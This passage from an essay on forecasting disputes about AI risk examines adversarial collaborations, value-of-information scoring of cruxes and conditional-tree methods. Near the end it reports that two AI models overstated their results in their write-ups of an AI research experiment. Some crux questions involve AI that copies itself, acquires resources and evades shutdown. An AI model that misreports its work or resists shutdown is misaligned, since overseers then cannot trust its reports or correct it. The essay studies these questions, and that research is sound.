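A recent example is *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025). In two studies with 6,181 people in total, rival researchers tested whether conservatives, extremists on both sides, or neither group are less willing to change their beliefs in response to evidence. They summarized the result in the paper's subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question".

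Such mixed results are typical. Isch and colleagues surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. No one said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again. All 29 came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one, so the survey leaves out the people most likely to have had a bad experience.

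The method can also lead researchers to choose the wrong test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that a test for which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of the dispute.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The journal *Risk Analysis* published their article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

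The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10 percent. The groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

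| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest answer | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest answer | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. In log-odds it shrank by only 8 percent, from 2.5 orders of magnitude to 2.3, and about two-fifths of that came from a small increase in the sceptics' median. The sceptics' mean, however, moved away from the concerned group's. On a logarithmic scale, the widest disagreement was among the sceptics, whose highest initial answer was 30 million times their lowest.

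Even this modest narrowing may have had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study had no control group that made forecasts in April and May without talking to opponents, so it can't show how far the news alone moved people. With 11 people in a group, one person can also shift the median.

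The organisers chose 22 people who explained their views well and seemed collaborative. The group therefore can't represent everyone who worries or doesn't worry about AI, but its members should have found it easier than most to agree, which makes their failure to do so more informative.

Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff recommended or approved many of the concerned participants and suggested background reading for the sceptics. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency. The concerned group had no equivalent reading or sessions on the case against concern. This imbalance should have made the sceptics more concerned, but their views hardly changed.

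### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups had misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different worldviews.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents wrote. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants saw no reliable way to give AI safe goals and expected competition to make companies careless. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that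 many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as a cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. In a stricter test, other sceptics would try to tell a real sceptic's summary from an opponent's imitation.

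Expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. Participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, but resolving one of the best by 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 percent.

The groups' long-run forecasts differed much more, and they were the part of the study closest to the question of a ceiling. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.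 Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few percent of tasks might take far longer to automate than the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag well behind software. AI might run out of useful training data. Societies might also decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20 percent chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4 percent.

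A shortage of data would be a reason to expect a nearby ceiling, but slow progress in robotics and limited deployment are compatible with a very distant one. Two sceptics could both answer 2450 even if one puts the ceiling at 10³ times today's level and the other at 10¹⁵. The 405-year gap shows that people who agree on when AI will overtake humans at most work can still disagree enormously about what follows, but not how much of that disagreement is about capability. An interviewer could find out by asking separately how capable AI would become if nobody restricted it, and how much power AI that capable would have.

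The groups also looked closer together when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being caused by AI.

| At least one bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

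The columns don't add up to 100 percent because each figure is a separate median. The totals of 30 and 40 percent are close, but the two groups had different events in mind. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the median was 0.02 percent among the sceptics and 12 percent in the other group, a 600-fold difference. For a severe fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, the sceptics were more pessimistic, with a median of 4 percent against 2 percent.

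Differences in worldview are the hardest explanation to test. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for other species.

One concerned participant thought that both groups were multiplying the probabilities of a list of events, but starting from opposite outcomes. Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out. Five such events, each with a 50 percent chance, give a 3 percent risk of extinction. Concerned people list what must go right for humanity to survive. Three such events, each with a 70 percent chance, give a 34 percent chance of survival and a 66 percent risk of extinction. Both calculations treat the events as independent, which they probably aren't, and a longer list makes either outcome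 look less likely. Estimates of the ceiling have the same weakness, because someone can list either the inventions AI would need to gain ten orders of magnitude or the routes to improvement that would all have to fail for it to stop sooner.

A forum reader doubted that these habits reflect a general worldview, because the concerned participants might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI. Another suggested that these participants had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues have no data on how the same people reason about other subjects, so they can't settle the question.

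### Two readings of the result

Perhaps the participants were right to change their minds so little, because arguments provide little evidence about the distant future, and most participants had presumably heard the main ones before. Even real evidence may not bring people together. Suppose both groups see something that is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptics should go from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and the concerned group from 25 to 40 percent. Both groups would have reasoned correctly, but their odds would still differ by a factor of 333. Moving the sceptics to 25 percent would take evidence that is 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and nobody could offer that in a video call. The project also had no experiment to run, since its questions would mostly resolve in 2030, and experiments are what make adversarial collaborations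 most persuasive.

On a less charitable reading, people's worldviews stop them from giving opposing arguments their due. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior probabilities can't keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge. An opponent's considered opinion is itself evidence, and ignoring it needs a justification. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people may not share priors, which weakens the conclusion. But each group in the study expected to learn a good deal if its own peers changed their minds, and much less if people on the other side did. That looks more like a judgement about whom to trust than about AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, see a similar problem in their own disputes. They argue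 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

If worldviews are the obstacle, either side could be stubborn. A forum reader blamed the concerned group. The reader argued that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, and that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds because their view makes their own work enormously important. The warning about bias is reasonable, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within two years, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

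The two readings predict different responses to new information. If the arguments failed only because they contained nothing new, the same people should respond to facts they haven't seen. If the arguments failed because of people's worldviews, new facts should fail too.

### When people learn something new

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard University in March 2026. The survey compared newcomers with people who already knew the arguments. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a 13-minute talk. Kestin then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Both surveys asked for the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI development goes largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both, the mean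 estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

Almost all of the increase came from people who knew less about the subject. Those with a little prior knowledge raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, those with a moderate amount by 10, and those with a great deal by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. We would expect this if arguments mainly persuade people who haven't heard them before. That may also explain why a short talk changed people's estimates more than 80 hours of work changed the sceptics' estimates.

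The evidence is limited because the audience chose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the speaker helped write the study, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The event also created a disagreement. Beforehand, estimates had no significant relation to how much people knew, but afterwards the less knowledgeable were more worried. A persuasive presentation of one side can make an audience disagree more if the arguments are new to only some of its members.

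Checkable facts can change even strong beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, discussing the evidence for a favourite conspiracy theory with an AI system substantially and durably reduced people's belief in it. The effect also appeared when participants thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the facts caused much of it. But people can often check claims about past events against a record, and no such record exists for claims about AI in 2100.

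The best comparison with the 2023 study is an adversarial collaboration that did produce new data. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps of psychologists. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the main disagreements and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the proposals and ran two experiments, which found that people did overestimate more in that case. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses.

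Mellers and colleagues did not compare their adversarial collaboration with one that didn't use language models, so the models may have made no difference to the outcome. In a dispute about the ceiling, language models could most plausibly help with the tedious first stage of working out which of two experts' many assumptions conflict.

Arguments seem to have failed in the 2023 study largely because the participants had so little to observe. Worldviews probably matter too, mainly by determining which observations would change each side's mind. New data doesn't always persuade people, though, and some scholars thought their opponents had moved too little in response to it.

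### Joint essays and debates

Opponents can also write down what they agree on, without running a test. In April 2025, one group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that automates AI research soon leads to superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change. That November, members of both camps co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Three of them had spent two days at a workshop in July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they felt it represented their views.

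The essay lists 11 points of agreement. For example, both sides think AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and may still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They differ mainly about what comes later. The three scenario authors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything humans can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kapoor and colleagues also say that they disagree about the upper bound of AI's capabilities. As in the 2023 study, opponents with similar forecasts for the next few years can have very different views of the ceiling.

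A joint essay by opponents is better at showing where they disagree than who is right, and their agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Because Alpoge took part, the proof may not count as independent work by an AI, but the shared forecast already looks too cautious.

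Live debate is quicker and lets each side respond at once, but it usually leaves no record of what would change the speakers' minds. On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed much more than expected. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, compared with 333 for the initial medians in the 2023 study. Both thought the situation serious enough to need a plan, but they disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and how much we can infer from current AI mostly seeming nice.

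Erdil now gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. An earlier interview with Patel opened with the claim that human-level AI would take another three decades. The two milestones may differ, and neither conversation includes before-and-after forecasts, so we can't tell whether debate, recent progress in AI or a difference in definition explains the earlier date. Repeated debate hasn't settled whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. According to a sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate on that question in 2011 and planned a panel on it for October 2026.

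An adversarial collaboration on the ceiling would need a test that gives results within months. One candidate is to measure how much new training methods improve AI when computing power stays the same, a figure Davidson has asked AI companies to publish. People who think past software progress depended on growing computing power should predict a much smaller gain than Davidson would, and both sides could write down their predictions before a company ran the comparison. The result would be better evidence of how fast AI can approach the ceiling than of how high the ceiling is, so the two sides would first have to agree on how much the result should change their estimates of the height.

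## Finding cruxes with conditional forecasts

Before two people run a test of their disagreement, they need to know whether the result would change their minds. They can find out with conditional forecasts, which assume a particular answer to another question. In the 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for three probabilities for each possible crux: that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, that the event in the crux happens, and that AI causes a catastrophe if that event happens. These determine a fourth, the chance of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen. The researchers used the four numbers to calculate how much one person would learn from the answer and how much it would reduce the disagreement between two people.

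### Value of information

The value of information is how much a person expects to change their forecast on learning the answer to a question. Let u be the person's current probability of catastrophe, c the probability that the answer is yes, and u₁ and u₀ the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. Then

value of information = c × K(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × K(u₀, u),

where K(x, y) = x × log(x/y) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

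K measures how much a forecaster's logarithmic score should improve when they replace the forecast y with x, assuming x is the correct probability. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred this measure to percentage points because they thought a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a rise from 15 to 18 percent.

In their example, Alice sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and resist shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent if AI does this and fall to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. With base-10 logarithms, the question's value of information to Alice is 0.0045. This is about 2 percent of the maximum, 0.217, which she would get from a question that revealed whether the catastrophe happens.

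The maximum score is much lower for people who are nearly certain. It is 0.0034 for someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, about a seventieth of the maximum for someone at 25 percent. The two groups' scores are therefore easier to compare as shares of each person's maximum.

An alarming event has little value of information if forecasters think it is very unlikely. The median sceptic's forecast would have risen from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. But the sceptics thought this had only about a 0.2 percent chance of happening, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

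### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding what each person's logarithmic score would gain from switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For two probabilities a and b, this simplifies to

D = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b).

The value of discrimination is the current D minus the average D after the answer:

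value of discrimination = D now − [q × D after yes + (1 − q) × D after no].

The two people usually disagree about how likely a yes is, so q is the probability implied by the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means they should expect to end up further apart.

Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 60 percent and is 99 percent sure that AGI will arrive. The other puts both at 1 percent, but would raise the risk of catastrophe to 60 percent if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't, because the second person would then lower their estimate of the risk to 0.4 percent. Here q is 50 percent, so the average disagreement afterwards is about 0.77, a fall of 40 percent.

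### How the cruxes scored

No question in the 2023 study came close to 40 percent. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, this question reduced the disagreement by 5.35 percent.

Yael, as one of the pair was called, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 percent, and Blake, the other, put it at 0.2 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the dangerous capabilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Given a 22 percent chance that evaluators find the capabilities, the average gap is about 21.7 points, or 4.6 percent smaller than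 before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, apparently because they applied the 5.35 percent, which is a fall in D, to the gap in percentage points.) The two would therefore converge mainly if evaluators didn't find the capabilities and Yael lowered the estimate in response.

The table shows this question and six others. The first two columns of numbers give the median value of information as a share of the maximum, and the last gives the median change in disagreement between opponents. All the events have a deadline of about 2030.

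| Event | Value to concerned group | Value to sceptics | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | −5.35% |
| AI writes and deploys new AI software | 0.40% | 0.03% | −1.58% |
| AI efficiency improves 100-fold in a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | −1.43% |
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.09% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 0.48% | 0.00% | +1.01% |
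| AI solves new mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0.00% | +1.64% |
| Leading AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | +10.33% |

Economic growth and most capability milestones scored low. More than half the participants saw no clear link between 4 percent growth and AI risk, and some thought growth could signal both more powerful AI and better control over it. A score of zero can therefore mean that a question is irrelevant or that its implications cancel out. In *adversarial-collab*, the data released by the Forecasting Research Institute, the question of whether AI would contribute to severe cyberattacks had zero value for a sceptic with the pseudonym Eve, who put the risk at 3 percent either way.

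The low score for mathematics is striking now that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported. In 2023 the median concerned participant said their estimate would stay at 20 percent if AI solved new mathematical problems, and the median sceptic said theirs would stay at 0.12 percent. By their own account, the proof, one of the most impressive achievements of recent years, should have changed the dispute very little.

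The answer to the question about safety researchers would probably widen the disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, gave a 20 percent chance that at least three of five named researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, Riley's own estimate would fall from 30 to 15 percent. If they didn't, it would rise to about 34 percent. Claire, a sceptic, gave only a 1 percent chance that the researchers would do this, and her estimate wouldn't change either way. Averaging the two participants' odds gives about a 5 percent chance that it will happen, so Riley will probably become more worried while Claire stays near zero.

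These rankings come from 11 people in each group, who mostly spent about ten minutes on a question. When the researchers resampled the participants, a few of the top questions kept their places, but the order of many others was unreliable. Individuals also had better cruxes than the group medians suggest. The median concerned participant's own best question gave 5.3 percent of the maximum, and the median sceptic's gave 9.5 percent.

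### Why a large gap may have no strong crux

One question can't easily close a gap of many orders of magnitude. In an invented example, expert A expects AI software to improve by 4 orders of magnitude before it reaches the ceiling, and expert B expects 14. They consider whether efficiency gains will slow by the end of 2029.

| | Current estimate | If gains slow | If they don't | Chance of slowing |
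|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 60% |
| Expert B | 14 | 10 | 15 | 20% |
| Gap | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | |

At the average 40 percent chance of slowing, the expected gap is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 8.5 orders of magnitude. The question therefore closes 15 percent of the gap. That would have made it an excellent crux in the 2023 study, but the experts here would still differ by a factor of about 300 million.

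Each expert also expects the other's estimate to move. A thinks slowing is likely and so expects B's estimate to fall to 12 on average, while B expects A's to rise to 5. Neither can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, because they would then have a reason to change it now. If both gave slowing the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 10.

A good crux must therefore be an event whose probability the experts disagree about and whose outcome would change their estimates a lot. The expected narrowing here is half the difference in their probabilities times the sum of their swings, or 0.2 × (2.5 + 5) = 1.5. To halve the gap with the same probabilities, the swings would have to add up to 25 orders of magnitude. For example, A's estimate would have to range from 0 to 10 and B's from 2 to 17, depending on a few years of data. Few experts would change their estimates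 that much because of one observation.

Low probabilities set a similar limit. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that 2030 is early in the period to 2100, and that opponents may imagine different versions of the same event. For example, a worried person asked about AI that resists shutdown may picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that only technically qualifies.

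Several weak cruxes together might narrow the gap more than any one would alone. If each of 14 questions independently removed 5 percent of the remaining gap, together they would cut it by about half. But many cruxes overlap, and the 2023 study didn't measure what people would believe after several surprises at once.

A question can be very useful to someone relying on the experts even if its answer hardly brings them together. Suppose we start with equal trust in A and B, so our average estimate is 9 orders of magnitude. If gains slow, which A thought three times as likely as B did, A's weight should rise to 75 percent. The experts' revised estimates of 3 and 10 are still far apart, but our average falls to 4.75. If gains don't slow, B's weight rises to 67 percent and our average to 11.8.

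### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic way to choose forecasting questions, which usually come from someone's sense of what is interesting. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person first estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events that they thought at least 10 percent likely and that would substantially change this estimate. Sometimes they did this assuming that an earlier event had happened. The linked events form a tree, with a forecast of extinction at the end of each branch.

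The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding their outcomes. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher on informativeness than all ten popular questions. For events with a deadline of 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. For later deadlines they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

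A question about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and be met with an ineffectual response scored highest, at 6.3 percent of the maximum. A question about governments' use of AI scored 3.6 percent. It asks, for instance, whether AI systems will freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year. The best popular question scored only 0.28 percent. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions and the chance of extinction given each answer.

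The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users often choose questions that matter in themselves rather than for what they indicate about other outcomes. The eight judges were also relatively sceptical about AI risk and preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had made AI safe. As in the 2023 study, a question that informs one side may be nearly useless to the other.

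A deeper problem is that these scores depend on people's predictions of their own future beliefs. Nobody knows yet whether people will change their minds as much as they predict. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

The method took a lot of work, so they recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. An interviewer could ask what an expert might see by 2029 that would move their ceiling estimate by at least two orders of magnitude. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests also using such answers to borrow the structure of someone else's model and fill in your own probabilities. If expert A does this with B's model and still gets a ceiling near 4, the two experts disagree about the inputs, but if A gets 14 and doesn't believe it, they disagree about the model.

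### Splitting disagreement into parts

Conditional forecasts can also show where a disagreement comes from, even if no single event would settle it. By the law of total variance, the variance of a linear pool is the experts' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. If the experts also make forecasts for several scenarios, we can split the total further:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, I] | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

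Y is the quantity, S is the scenario, I is an expert chosen at random, and E means the average. The first term measures each expert's uncertainty within a scenario. The second measures disagreement between experts who assume the same scenario. The third measures how much the average forecast differs between scenarios, and it can be split into each expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and disagreement between experts about the scenarios' probabilities.

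Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to find out why people disagree about AI's effects on the US economy. They surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic outcomes overall and under specific scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks.

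The average economist gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet the median forecast for growth in 2030 was an ordinary 2.5 percent a year. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert forecast for 2050 was only about 4 percent, though the middle half of answers ranged from 3 to 7 percent. Forecasts varied much less between the groups than within them.

The table shows the sources of variance in the experts' forecasts of growth in 2050, with the slow and moderate scenarios combined. The last column applies the same formula to the invented experts A and B, with slower efficiency gains as one scenario and no slowing as the other. Their uncertainty within each scenario is zero only because the example gives each expert a single number per scenario.

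| Source of variance | Economic growth in 2050 | Ceiling, experts A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' uncertainty within a scenario | 69% | 0% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 26% | 57% |
| Experts' uncertainty about the scenario | 4% | 36% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 0.3% | 7% |

The disagreement about growth is therefore almost entirely about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI will progress. This contradicts the view that economists expect modest economic effects mainly because they expect modest AI progress.

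However, the method may understate the importance of AI progress. The scenarios end in 2030, so two people who assume rapid progress until then can still expect very different AI in 2050, and the formula counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities also accounts for little of the variance, because most experts think rapid progress would add only a percentage point or two to growth. It would account for much more among people who expect rapid progress to cause explosive growth.

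A survey about the ceiling could use the same design. Experts would give probabilities for three ranges of yearly efficiency gain up to 2029, such as below twofold, two- to fivefold and above fivefold. For each range, they would give their 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile for the ceiling, in orders of magnitude. Analysts should calculate the variance of these exponents, not of the factors.

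If the results looked like those for A and B, knowing whether gains will slow would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Even the 36 percent overstates how much slowing matters to each expert. A's estimates for the two scenarios differ by 2.5 orders of magnitude and B's by 5, but the pooled averages differ by 7.1 because A's estimate gets more weight in the scenario with slowing and B's gets more weight in the scenario without it.

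The scenarios can also be assumptions about the present. Experts could estimate the ceiling assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and then assuming 10¹⁷. If their answers stayed far apart under both assumptions, more neuroscience would do little to settle the dispute, and they should examine their models instead.

### What we could observe within a few years

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreements about AGI to three cruxes: whether current methods have limits that more computing power can't overcome, how fast capable AI will spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. The crux about limits bears most directly on the capability ceiling. The speed of improvement matters because a distant ceiling has little effect if progress towards it is very slow. The spread of AI through the economy is weak evidence about the ceiling or the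 speed of improvement, since companies could be slow to adopt even extremely capable systems.

The following questions are candidates for cruxes about the ceiling. No study appears to have measured how informative experts would find them.

| Question | Answer that would suggest less room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Do yearly efficiency gains at constant training compute shrink? | They shrink even though research effort keeps growing |
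| Do much larger training runs help with unfamiliar kinds of problems? | They help very little |
| Does AI become far more efficient than humans at learning? | It stalls near the human level |
| How much computation does it take to train the first AI that can replace AI researchers? | Far less than 10²⁸ operations |
| Can AI invent training methods as good as the best human ones? | It can't, so progress towards the ceiling is slower |

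**Efficiency gains.** Slower gains would be good evidence for a nearby ceiling under some models and almost none under others. Suppose software becomes 27 times better, which takes three years at a threefold yearly gain. In Ord's equation, a ceiling 4 orders of magnitude away would reduce the growth rate by only 0.3 percent, too little to detect. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research fall steadily until the ceiling. They would be down by 36 percent with a ceiling 4 orders away and by 10 percent with one 14 orders away. If research effort kept growing at the same rate, the yearly gain would drop from threefold to about twofold in the first case and 2.7-fold in the second. The experts would have to agree on a model before they could conclude much from the result. They would also have to adjust for research effort, because AI that speeds up research could hide the decline.

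AI companies haven't published the data that this test needs, but a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible offers a partial substitute. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that one human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems helped with four recent improvements. The contest records how hard further gains are to find, but it measures only reductions in the computation needed to reach the same result.

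**Larger training runs.** Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence on limits to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to do better on existing tests, so only results on unfamiliar problems would distinguish their views. Good tests of unfamiliar problems are hard to design because a model may have seen similar ones in training. Sarma and colleagues also cite estimates suggesting that language models will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If artificial training data proved a poor substitute, that would be evidence for a nearer practical limit.

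**Learning efficiency.** Davidson and Houlden's high estimates depend on AI eventually learning far more efficiently than humans. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. One game is a narrow test, and experts with either view of the ceiling might expect AI to match humans. AI that learned many different skills with a hundredth of the practice humans need would be much stronger evidence against a low ceiling.

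**Computation for an automated researcher.** Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, but none of them has replaced a company's researchers. Until a model does, the question of how much training computation an automated researcher needs stays open. A low figure would mean that AI is closer to automating research, but it would not imply a lower capability ceiling.

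The most direct test so far of whether AI can invent new methods is from October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

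The test covers only one human technique, and it sets a high bar because the researchers already knew that technique had worked, while many human ideas fail. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

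AI does much better when the goal is clear and easy to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on making a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task. Measurements like this are more reliable than asking people how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

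Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* can be used to track automation more broadly, because it divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. If the ratings for coding rose while those for choosing research questions stayed low, the remaining human work could become a bottleneck. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since companies may need it just to maintain the current pace as problems get harder.

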